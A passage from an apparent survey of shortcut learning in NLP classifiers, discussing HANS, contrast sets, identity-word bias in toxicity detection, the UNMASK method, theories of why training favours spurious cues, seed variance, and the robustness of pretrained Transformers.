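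DIIN's accuracy falls a lot on the hard examples, but the model must still have used the premise much of the time. fastText got all of these examples wrong, so a classifier that followed exactly the same cues would have scored 0% on them. Some of the hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the cues. For example, those with a wrong or debatable label are likely to be in the hard subset, because any classifier is likely to miss them.

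In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that partial-input baselines cannot establish that a full classifier ignores the premise. A classifier that never sees a premise can learn only the cues. They took examples that a partial-input baseline had classified correctly and edited the rest of the input so that a different label became correct. For example, an edit might keep the hypothesis "Nobody is reading" but change the premise from a woman with a book to an empty library. The word "Nobody" would still suggest contradiction, but the correct label would now be entailment. They found that classifiers trained on the full input still used the context, even when this meant overriding a strong cue.

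This result does not extend to every task. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a similar test, in which researchers replaced one part of the input with the same part of another example and checked whether the prediction changed. In this test, reliance on partial-input cues depended mainly on the dataset. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. The researchers moved one cue within an input and left the actual error in place, so only the cue could explain a changed answer.

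A partial-input baseline can also fail on a dataset that is full of artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. The two code words together determined the label. For example, if the code words are written as letters, B in the hypothesis meant entailment when the premise contained A, but contradiction when it contained C. Neither code word reveals the label by itself, so a classifier that sees only one sentence learns nothing from them, but a classifier that sees both can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

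Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real data. They gave a BERT classifier each SNLI hypothesis and just the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, so the noun helped with a net 15% of the examples that had seemed free of artifacts. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera". No reader could infer a contradiction from that, but people in SNLI's photo captions tend to smile at cameras, and similar pairs in the training data were contradictions. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI datasets and models, adds that a baseline's success does not show which cues it used.

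### HANS and the three overlap shortcuts

The RoBERTa-large classifier in Joshi and colleagues' experiment did badly on HANS, a challenge set that tests whether a classifier predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is built from the premise's words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) wrote templates for three versions of this shortcut and used them to generate 30,000 sentence pairs, half of them entailments. They counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. The shortcut fails on the examples below, and the last two columns give the accuracy of BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

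| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Accuracy on entailments | Accuracy on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made of the premise's words follows | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of the premise's words follows | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
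| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit of the premise follows | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

The same classifier, BERT, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it answered "entailment" almost every time, and its six scores average about 55%. Guessing would give a similar average, but each of the six scores would be about 50%. Three older models trained only on MultiNLI showed the same pattern, scoring between 1% and 11% on the non-entailments. BERT did slightly better than these models, but McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether that was because of its pretraining or its architecture. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, does considerably better on HANS.

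Scores also varied a lot between templates. BERT got 0% when the subject and object swapped places, but 39% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It got half of the pairs right when the hypothesis repeated a clause that followed "if" or "unless", but none when the hypothesis repeated the other clause. For example, "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" does not entail that the doctors resigned. A single rule about overlap therefore describes BERT's behaviour well on most templates but only roughly on others.

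To make the test fairer, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each grammatical pattern the test required. They also gave part of HANS to people. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy and crowdworkers averaged 76%. Other researchers had measured human accuracy on MultiNLI at 92%, so HANS is harder for crowdworkers too, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Difficulty alone would therefore not explain why nearly all of BERT's errors were on non-entailments.

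### Whether a failure shows a shortcut or missing examples

A classifier may fail a challenge set only because its training data has few or no examples like those in the set. MultiNLI contains 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A classifier could learn to treat these negation examples as exceptions and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

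In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed a way to investigate why a classifier fails a challenge set. The researcher fine-tunes the classifier on a small number of challenge examples, then tests it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. If it now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked examples of that kind. If it still fails the challenge set, the model itself may be unable to handle the phenomenon. If it improves on the challenge set but gets worse on the original test set, the two datasets may conflict, for example because they were labeled differently. Liu and colleagues tried this on several challenge sets and found that some stopped being difficult after the classifier trained on a few examples, while others remained hard.

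In a larger experiment along the same lines, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples and retrained each model. BERT then scored 100% in all six HANS categories, so it was clearly capable of making these distinctions. Its MultiNLI score stayed about the same (84.4%, up from 84.1%). The model that ignores word order could not learn all of the distinctions and still got only 26% of the lexical overlap non-entailments right.

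But BERT could also get a perfect score on the same templates by memorising them, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some templates left out. For non-entailments in which a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates the subject from the verb, BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap version rose from 25% to 97%, although it had not trained on that template. The extra training also made BERT worse on some passives. Beforehand, it had correctly judged that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". When the only passives in the extra data were ones that did not entail their hypotheses, its accuracy on passives like this one fell to 0%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned a new shortcut, which was to treat every passive premise as a non-entailment.

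"Right for the Wrong Reasons" also tested BERT on another research group's dataset, which uses comparisons such as one animal being nastier than another. Extra training on HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailments from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%, possibly because most HANS sentences are short.

The objection is therefore correct that missing examples caused the failure, or at least much of it, but the original classifier could still have used a shortcut. In the earlier invented film reviews, more counterexamples would also teach a classifier to ignore the directors' names, but until then it would still misclassify favorable reviews of Brown's films. The retraining does rule out the stronger claim that BERT could not represent the difference between "the doctors visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctors".

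### Small changes to real examples

HANS sentences come from templates and sound unnatural, so a classifier's behaviour on them may not carry over to ordinary text. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Experts on a dataset, often the people who created it, make small changes to examples from its test set that usually reverse the correct label. For example, they might change "I never wanted this film to end" to "I only wanted this film to end". The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Because most of the text stays the same, a classifier that judges a review by a director's name, its length or its topic will give both versions the same label and get one of them wrong.

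Gardner, Artzi and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets by having experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct label. Accuracy was lower than on the original tests, by as much as 25%. One advantage over HANS is that the experts do not need to suspect a particular cue. However, a wrong answer does not identify the cue, and the classifier may have failed to understand the new phrase rather than followed a shortcut. Experts who write many edits may also develop habits, as the crowdworkers did.

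Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which a classifier reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two assumptions would make the reason support the claim. BERT reached 77% accuracy, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao because the choice often depends on background knowledge that the text does not provide. They found that words such as "not" in the assumptions helped predict which one was correct.

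To remove these cues, they added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. The answer switches because the alternative assumption links the reason to the opposite claim. Every word in the assumptions now occurred equally often in right and wrong answers, and all the models they tested performed at chance on this version of the data. A shortcut is a more convincing explanation here than for most contrast sets, because the edit cancels the suspected cue exactly and changes very little else. Negated claims are slightly harder to process, but this alone is unlikely to reduce a classifier that understood the arguments from near-human accuracy to chance.

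### Identity words in toxicity detection

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that classifiers trained on comments in which identity words were correlated with toxicity gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues tested for this with templates, keeping a sentence fixed and substituting one identity word after another. A difference in scores between "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man" can only come from the substituted word. Since both sentences are harmless, this is a clean example of the invariance test from the previous section.

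Because templates are short artificial sentences, they don't show how often a classifier makes such errors on real comments. The CivilComments dataset is better suited to measuring this. The version in WILDS has about 269,000 training comments from online discussions, labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Splitting each identity's comments into toxic and non-toxic gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

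Accuracy in the worst of these groups is much lower than the average. In *UNMASK* (2026), Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments with ordinary ERM and measured 92.6% accuracy on average but 59.0% in the worst group. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%. These figures are means over three training runs.

Worst-group accuracy can show that a classifier performs poorly on some comments, but researchers still need to edit the identity word to show that the word is responsible. In a group of harmless comments, the classifier's errors are false alarms, which the shortcut "identity word means toxic" would produce. In a group of toxic comments, its errors are missed insults. The classifier might miss them because it associates an identity with harmless text, but also because the insults are indirect or because toxic comments are rare in the training data.

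### UNMASK: proposing shortcuts and testing them automatically

Someone had to think of word overlap before HANS could exist, and of identity words before anyone could write templates for them. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to automate this step, published in August 2026 as UNMASK. Their program works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of computer code that returns true or false for any example, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the hypothesis. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, looks for mistakes in the code, and the program merges patterns that are nearly the same.
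2. The program tests whether each pattern goes with a label in one part of the data, then repeats the test on another part. It requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present. It ranks the surviving patterns by the strength of the link and by how common and how predictive they are, and keeps the top ten.
3. It runs the trained classifier on examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the pattern's usual label more often there than on examples without the pattern, the pattern goes through to the final test.
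4. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. Qwen3-32B judges the label of each new version without knowing what it should be, and GPT-4o tries again if the answer is wrong. The program then measures how far the classifier's probability for the pattern's usual label has fallen. If the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and is statistically significant, it concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

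On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, which the program reduced to 172 distinct patterns and then to ten. BERT used nine of these and RoBERTa used six. Both models used three versions of word overlap as evidence for entailment, negation in the hypothesis as evidence for contradiction, and a hypothesis much longer than the premise as evidence for a neutral label. UNMASK found the cues that Gururangan et al. and McCoy et al. had identified by hand. Removing word overlap lowered the probability BERT assigned to entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on the version. Removing negation lowered the probability it assigned to contradiction by about 8 points.

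In the negation test, UNMASK produces the kind of rewording that Veitch and colleagues only imagined, such as "will shrink" for "will not grow", and measures its effect. By this measure, BERT relies on the negation word more than the meaning of the sentence requires.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A person checked 50 of the NLI rewrites and found that 45 clearly kept the correct label. In the other five, the rewrite softened or narrowed the original wording, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A good classifier should give the original label a lower probability in such cases. If that probability fell by 100 points in each of the five, the average fall across all 50 would be 10 points, which is about the size of the effects that UNMASK reports. That is an extreme assumption, and on a more lenient reading all 50 rewrites kept their label, but even a smaller effect would matter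 for the weaker patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that a rewrite changes other properties of the text and that the program usually removes several patterns at once, so each measured fall is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

Ravuru and Srivastava point out that neither model appeared to use the pattern with the highest odds ratio of the ten (10.0), which combines "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. They take this as evidence that classifiers don't necessarily use a strong link in the data. The general claim is reasonable, but this pattern is a weak example. The estimated fall in probability was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation, and the test had only 27 pairs of examples and did not reach significance. RoBERTa provides better evidence, since its probabilities fell by less than 3 points for three more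 complicated contradiction patterns that BERT used, with 47 to 78 pairs for each pattern.

On two datasets of film reviews, UNMASK found patterns such as the presence of "excellent" or "awful", but removing them caused an average change of only 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other. BERT may still use "excellent" when it is present. The rewritten review had to stay positive, so it expressed the same opinion in other words, and BERT used those instead. The test detects reliance on particular words only when the classifier fails to get the same information from their replacements.

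The results for CivilComments are harder to accept. BERT used all ten of the patterns that UNMASK found, and six of them contain words for race, religion or sexual orientation. Removing these lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. However, the program removed other patterns in the same comment at the same time, so it may have removed an insult along with the identity word. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the rest, nine of the ten still affected BERT. Removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" caused the largest fall, 67 points. UNMASK counts these words as a shortcut, but insults help make a comment toxic, just as "excellent" helps make a review positive.

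## Why training on labelled data favours shortcuts

Classifiers rely on shortcuts for two reasons. Sometimes the shortcut is the best available evidence about the training labels, and a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes on in-distribution data. In other cases, the core feature is enough to get every label right, but training still produces a classifier that uses the shortcut. Researchers often don't distinguish between these cases, even though more data of the same kind can sometimes help in the second but cannot help in the first.

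### When the shortcut is the best available evidence

In the invented film reviews, the director's name agrees with the label 95% of the time, and half the reviews are positive. Suppose that a classifier can also read the reviewer's opinion, but that sarcasm and faint praise limit this reading to 90% accuracy. Suppose too that the name and the reading are independent given the label, so misreadings are no more common when the name misleads. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that a review is positive as a sum:

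ln [p(positive) / p(negative)] = ± ln(0.95/0.05) ± ln(0.90/0.10) = ± ln 19 ± ln 9 ≈ ± 2.94 ± 2.20

Each term has the sign of the label its evidence points to. When the name and the opinion both point to "positive", the sum is 5.14, which is a probability of 99.4%. When the name points to "positive" and the opinion to "negative", the sum is 0.75, so the review is still positive with a probability of 68%. The best ID predictor therefore follows the name whenever the two conflict. Like the name rule, it is right on 95% of reviews and wrong on every counterexample. A million more reviews would give better estimates of 2.94 and 2.20 but would not change which is larger.

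ERM favours the shortcut over using the opinion alone. A classifier that used only the opinion would be right on 90% of the reviews, and its average cross-entropy loss would be 0.33 instead of 0.12. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on ID data.

If the classifier can read opinions correctly 97% of the time, the opinion contributes ln(0.97/0.03) ≈ 3.48 and outweighs the name. Accuracy on the counterexamples then rises from 0% to 97%, although overall accuracy rises only from 95% to 97%. A better representation of the text could help in this way, with the same labelled data and loss function. Adding counterexamples could also make the opinion outweigh the name. If they made up 15% of the reviews, the name would contribute only ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73.

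The jump is abrupt because the example treats all reviews as equally easy to read. Suppose instead that half the reviews are plain and half are ambiguous, and that the classifier reads the opinion correctly in 99% of the plain ones and 80% of the ambiguous ones. The best predictor follows the opinion in the plain reviews, where the opinion's log-odds are ln 99 ≈ 4.60, and the name in the ambiguous ones, where the opinion's log-odds are only ln 4 ≈ 1.39. It therefore gets about half of the counterexamples right. This partial reliance on the name is closer to what researchers find in real classifiers.

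Training on MultiNLI may favour the lexical overlap shortcut, which is to predict entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In the training data, examples that support this shortcut outnumber those that contradict it by 8.3 to 1. The best predictor would therefore go against the shortcut only when the rest of the sentence pair favoured non-entailment by more than 8.3 to 1.

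### When the core feature would suffice

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ruled out this statistical explanation by studying tasks in which the core feature always determines the label. They also made the tasks easy in other ways, such as giving the cue only two values in training and making it independent of the core feature given the label.

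In the simplest such task, the opinion is +1 in every positive review and −1 in every negative one, and the name is +1 for Adams and −1 for Brown. A linear classifier's score is the weighted sum of the two, and many choices of weights classify every training review correctly. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss, eventually approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights (measured by the sum of their squares) that give every positive review a score of at least 1 and every negative one a score of at most −1. Here it gives the opinion a weight of 1 and the name a weight of 0, even though the name agrees with 95% of the labels. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two reasons why training can still produce a classifier that uses the name.

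One reason is known as geometric skew. The faintest opinion among the 950 reviews where the name agrees with the label is likely to be fainter than the faintest among the 50 counterexamples. Suppose their strengths are 0.2 and 1 respectively. A classifier that ignores the name needs a weight of 5 on the opinion to give the faintest review a score of 1. Weights of 1.67 on the opinion and 0.67 on the name also give every review a score of at least 1, and the sum of their squares is 3.2 instead of 25. The max-margin classifier minimises this sum, so it uses the name. It gets all 1,000 training reviews right, but it misclassifies a new counterexample with an opinion of strength 0.2, because the score is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33.

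For any linear task that meets their conditions, Nagarajan and colleagues prove limits on the weight w_sp that the max-margin classifier gives the cue:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

Here r is the size of the weights that a classifier using only the core feature needs to fit the counterexamples alone, divided by the size it needs to fit all the training data. If r is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6, which is enough to misclassify examples near the boundary when the cue reverses. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. Nagarajan and colleagues observed in images that larger datasets need larger weights. The theorem does not explain this, but they suspect that larger datasets contain harder examples.

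Statistical skew can occur even when the max-margin classifier ignores the cue, because gradient descent approaches that classifier extremely slowly. At the start of training, every review has about the same loss and an equal effect on the weights. In the simplest task, 95% of the reviews push the name's weight up and 5% push it down, so it initially grows 0.9 times as fast as the opinion's weight. By the time the classifier fits the training data well, the losses are so small that each update barely corrects the weights.

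With an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy here, the name's weight settles at about ½ ln 19 ≈ 1.47, while the opinion's weight grows with the logarithm of training time. The name's weight is a fifth of the opinion's after about 3,600 units of time and a tenth after about 5.7 million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and shrinks more slowly when the cue is more reliable.

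One experiment isolated the effect of statistical skew on neural networks. The researchers made a balanced set of images in which every picture appeared with each version of the cue, then duplicated the pictures whose cue agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry of the data, yet networks trained on the skewed set relied on the cue more than those trained on the balanced set.

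None of their experiments used text, and the only one without images used a table of health records, where a linear classifier could predict obesity perfectly from features such as height and weight. For training, they selected 581 people whose use of public transport agreed with the label and 10 whose use did not. A max-margin classifier trained on these records was right on 99.5% of test cases where the transport cue agreed with the label and 57.2% of those where it did not.

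### Simple features and available features

Neural networks can also favour a cue because it requires a simpler rule, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The simplest feature in the paper needs one threshold, with positive examples above it and negative ones below. A more complex feature has seven alternating bands of positive and negative examples, so a classifier needs six thresholds.

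When both kinds of feature determined the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect on their predictions. This remained true with 249 complex features and one simple feature. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on one simple feature and one feature with three bands.

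In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% reliable and kept seven-band features that were 100% reliable. By the log-odds argument, a classifier should always follow a perfect feature, but the networks relied on the simple one and scored about 94% to 95% on ID test data. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the bands and scored 100%. Simplicity bias had therefore lowered accuracy even on ID data.

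These experiments used artificial numerical data and images of a handwritten digit placed above a picture of a vehicle. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations relied on such semi-synthetic data because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. Their paper gives a definition and a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

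This argument plausibly applies to text, but only indirectly. If a film review is represented as a list of word counts, a classifier needs only one weight to use the director's name, but it has to combine words to tell "not bad" from "not good". A pretrained network doesn't start from word counts, and it may already represent the reviewer's opinion in a form that is just as simple to use as the name.

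Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated each example from two hidden features, which they mixed into 100 input numbers. They made a feature more available by increasing its scale, and less available by passing it through extra layers of nonlinear functions. Their measure, shortcut bias, is the difference between a network's reliance on the shortcut and that of the statistically best classifier, so it excludes any reliance that the log-odds argument would justify.

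Hermann and colleagues found that networks favoured the more available feature when both features were 90% predictive. With a large enough difference in scale, the networks favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deep networks, for example, favoured a shortcut that was 85% predictive over a core feature that was 90% predictive when the shortcut's scale was 64 times as large. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively weak in linear ones. An image classifier also favoured the larger of two coloured shapes when the smaller one predicted the label better. The researchers did not test text, where a comparable case might be a reviewer who repeats a name many times but states an opinion once.

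They also proved, using several approximations, that this bias is absent from two-layer linear networks and present in networks with a common nonlinear function, ReLU. One approximation was that examples of the same type vary little. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped this assumption and found that linear networks can favour the majority's features as well. In their simplest case, the centres of the groups lie at right angles to one another, and a network trained on squared error gives each group's direction a weight of

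w = πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the variance within groups. If σ² and m are both 1, a group with 47.5% of the data has a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% has a weight of 0.02. As σ² approaches 0, both weights approach 1 and the groups' sizes stop mattering. Lim and colleagues also found that the preference can persist under training methods that limit the margin. Max-margin geometry is therefore not the only cause of shortcut learning, although their experiments too used only images and artificial data.

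### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can fit a counterexample without learning anything that applies to other texts. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this undermines the common remedy of giving rare groups more weight in the loss, so that each group counts equally. This reweighting worked fairly well for small models but failed for overparameterised ones, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example.

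One task was to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where most blond people are women. When training gave extra weight to rare groups, the smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% in the worst group, meaning the group with the highest error rate. The largest networks fitted every training example and had lower average error, but their worst-group error was over 60%. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every model size.

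Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. Among the 1,000 film reviews, a classifier that uses the name has to memorise the 50 counterexamples, while one that reads opinions with 90% accuracy has to memorise the roughly 100 reviews it misreads. Reweighting does not change these numbers. They proved that worst-group error can be at least two thirds in a linear model with enough inputs for memorisation, but stays below one quarter in a model without those inputs. The proof assumes a very large majority and a cue that is much easier to read than the core feature.

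Discarding majority examples makes the shortcut less accurate on the training data. If a developer kept 25 film reviews from each combination of name and label, predicting from the name would give the wrong label for 50 of the remaining 100 reviews, while predicting from the opinion would give the wrong label for about 10. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on the photographs, keeping 3.4% of the training data. Worst-group error fell to 15.1%, with an average error of 11.1%.

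The photograph experiments did not test text either, and larger language models do not generally rely more on shortcuts. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) fine-tuned several pretrained models with ordinary ERM. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.2% for GPT-2 medium to 70.8% for GPT-2 large. This doesn't contradict the photograph results, because Korakakis and colleagues did not reweight these models' training data, and the larger model may also have gained more from pretraining.

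Fine-tuned text classifiers can hold more information about the core feature than they use. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), fine-tuned BERT with ERM, then retrained only its last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 67% to 73% on MultiNLI and from about 61% to 79% on CivilComments, so the original last layer had given too little weight to information that would have helped on the rare groups.

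This does not show that the core feature alone would have been enough. In the invented reviews, if the classifier read opinions with 90% accuracy, retraining on balanced data would raise its accuracy on the counterexamples from 0% to 90%, simply because the name would no longer predict the label. The scores of 73% and 79% also suggest that BERT often misread the core feature, so the shortcut may still have helped on ID data.

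### Different classifiers with the same ID accuracy

Sometimes more than one rule fits a classifier's training data. Many settings of the weights may fit the in-distribution data equally well but give different answers on other data, which researchers call underspecification. Small chance differences in training can then determine how the classifier behaves on unfamiliar text.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much these accidents matter. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the added classification layer and the order of the training examples. They tested all 100 classifiers on MultiNLI's development set and on HANS. The non-entailment rows below show cases where the overlap shortcuts give the wrong answer.

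| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (ID) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS lexical overlap, entailments | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS lexical overlap, all non-entailments | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Non-entailments with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Non-entailments with a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Non-entailments with a passive premise | 0% | 4% | 1% |
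| HANS subsequence, non-entailments | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS constituent, non-entailments | 3% | 24% | 13% |

On MultiNLI, pairs of classifiers gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples on average, and all 100 classifiers were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples. Yet one classifier might never detect that swapping the subject and object changes the meaning, while another detected it two thirds of the time.

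This difference could hardly have shown up on MultiNLI. Counterexamples to the lexical overlap shortcut are so rare in its training data that, at the same rate, the development set would contain only six or seven. The range in accuracy from 83.6% to 84.8% is about 118 examples, so the effect of those six or seven on a classifier's score would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

In-distribution accuracy is sometimes less stable between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. Test-set error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Most of the variation in BERT-base came from the limited size of the test set. After correcting for this, the estimated standard deviations were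 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large.

Seed variation also affects how to read earlier results. The single BERT classifier in the original HANS study got 16% of the lexical overlap non-entailments right, but a rerun could have scored 5% or 55%. The standard deviation across the 100 runs was 12 points, so two runs of the same model would often differ by 17 points or more. Comparing two models on this part of HANS therefore requires many runs of each.

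McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end in many different low points of the loss that fit the training data about equally well. Later work on the same 100 classifiers supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the classifiers that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins. Gradually changing the weights to move from one basin to the other would raise the loss along the way.

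But chance does not explain everything. If training were equally likely to produce the overlap shortcut or a rule that respects word order, we would not expect an average score as low as 28% on lexical overlap non-entailments, when guessing would give 50%, or for all 100 classifiers to fail on passives. Korakakis and colleagues found an equally consistent failure in BERT classifiers trained to detect duplicate questions. Over five seeds, these scored 90.2% on in-distribution data and 33.8% on an out-of-distribution test, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on the latter.

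McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest making the outcome less arbitrary by using training data that covers more kinds of sentence, or models with stronger built-in tendencies towards some rules over others. Their 100 classifiers all started from the same pretrained BERT, so the study shows that this pretraining did not determine which rules each classifier learned, but it cannot show how different pretraining would have changed the result.

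## Whether pretrained models hold up better in new domains

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared pretrained classifiers with other kinds in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They concluded that pretrained models lose much less accuracy on text from new sources.

Their tests use ordinary text from other sources, so they provide only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

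### The 2020 comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues used seven datasets covering sentiment, NLI, reading comprehension and sentence similarity. They trained each model on one kind of text and tested it on another. For example, a model might train on reviews of American restaurants and then classify reviews of Japanese ones. They also paired SST-2, which contains short extracts from professional critics' film reviews, with IMDb, which contains full-length film reviews by ordinary viewers.

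The simplest of their thirteen models used word counts. Others used word2vec or GloVe, which give each word a fixed vector, a list of numbers learned from unlabelled text. These models combined the vectors by averaging them, with an LSTM (a network that reads a text one word at a time) or with a ConvNet (a network that looks for short sequences of words). The rest were pretrained Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and RoBERTa, in which a word's representation depends on the words around it.

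| Model | Trained on IMDb, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 85.9% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| word2vec, averaged | 84.8% | 68.5% | 81.4% | 76.4% |
| word2vec LSTM | 89.9% | 63.7% | 87.5% | 78.0% |
| word2vec ConvNet | 91.0% | 83.0% | 85.3% | 81.0% |
| GloVe, averaged | 83.5% | 77.5% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
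| GloVe LSTM | 91.3% | 79.9% | 87.4% | 82.1% |
| GloVe ConvNet | 91.0% | 80.0% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 87.5% |
| BERT Large | 92.9% | 88.6% | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 92.8% |

After training on IMDb, the word2vec LSTM scored 26 points lower on SST-2 than on IMDb, while RoBERTa scored only about 3 points lower. But the LSTM's drop was unusually large. The ConvNet with the same word vectors lost 8.0 points, and the model that averaged GloVe vectors lost about 6. When the models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the GloVe ConvNet lost 3.8 points, less than BERT Base (4.4) or BERT Large (5.3). The pretrained models were always the most accurate on the new source, but they did not always lose the fewest points.

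Tests of sentence similarity, scored by the correlation between a model's ratings and people's, give stronger evidence that pretrained models hold up better. When the models were trained on news headlines, the word2vec LSTM's correlation fell from 0.66 on other headlines to −0.02 on a different set of sentence pairs from the news, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.91 to 0.76. When they were trained on image captions, the LSTM's correlation fell from 0.76 on other image captions to 0.38 on video captions, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.94.

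Restaurant reviews were a much easier test. After training on reviews of American restaurants, the GloVe LSTM scored 88.0% on new reviews of American restaurants and 88.4% on reviews of Chinese ones, while RoBERTa fell from 93.0% to 90.8%. In reading comprehension, an older model trained on CNN articles scored 39.0% on CNN and 29.7% on the Daily Mail. But when trained on the Daily Mail, it still scored higher on CNN (36.9%) than on the Daily Mail (30.8%), so the Daily Mail questions were probably harder. Koh and colleagues raised this problem with generalisation gaps.

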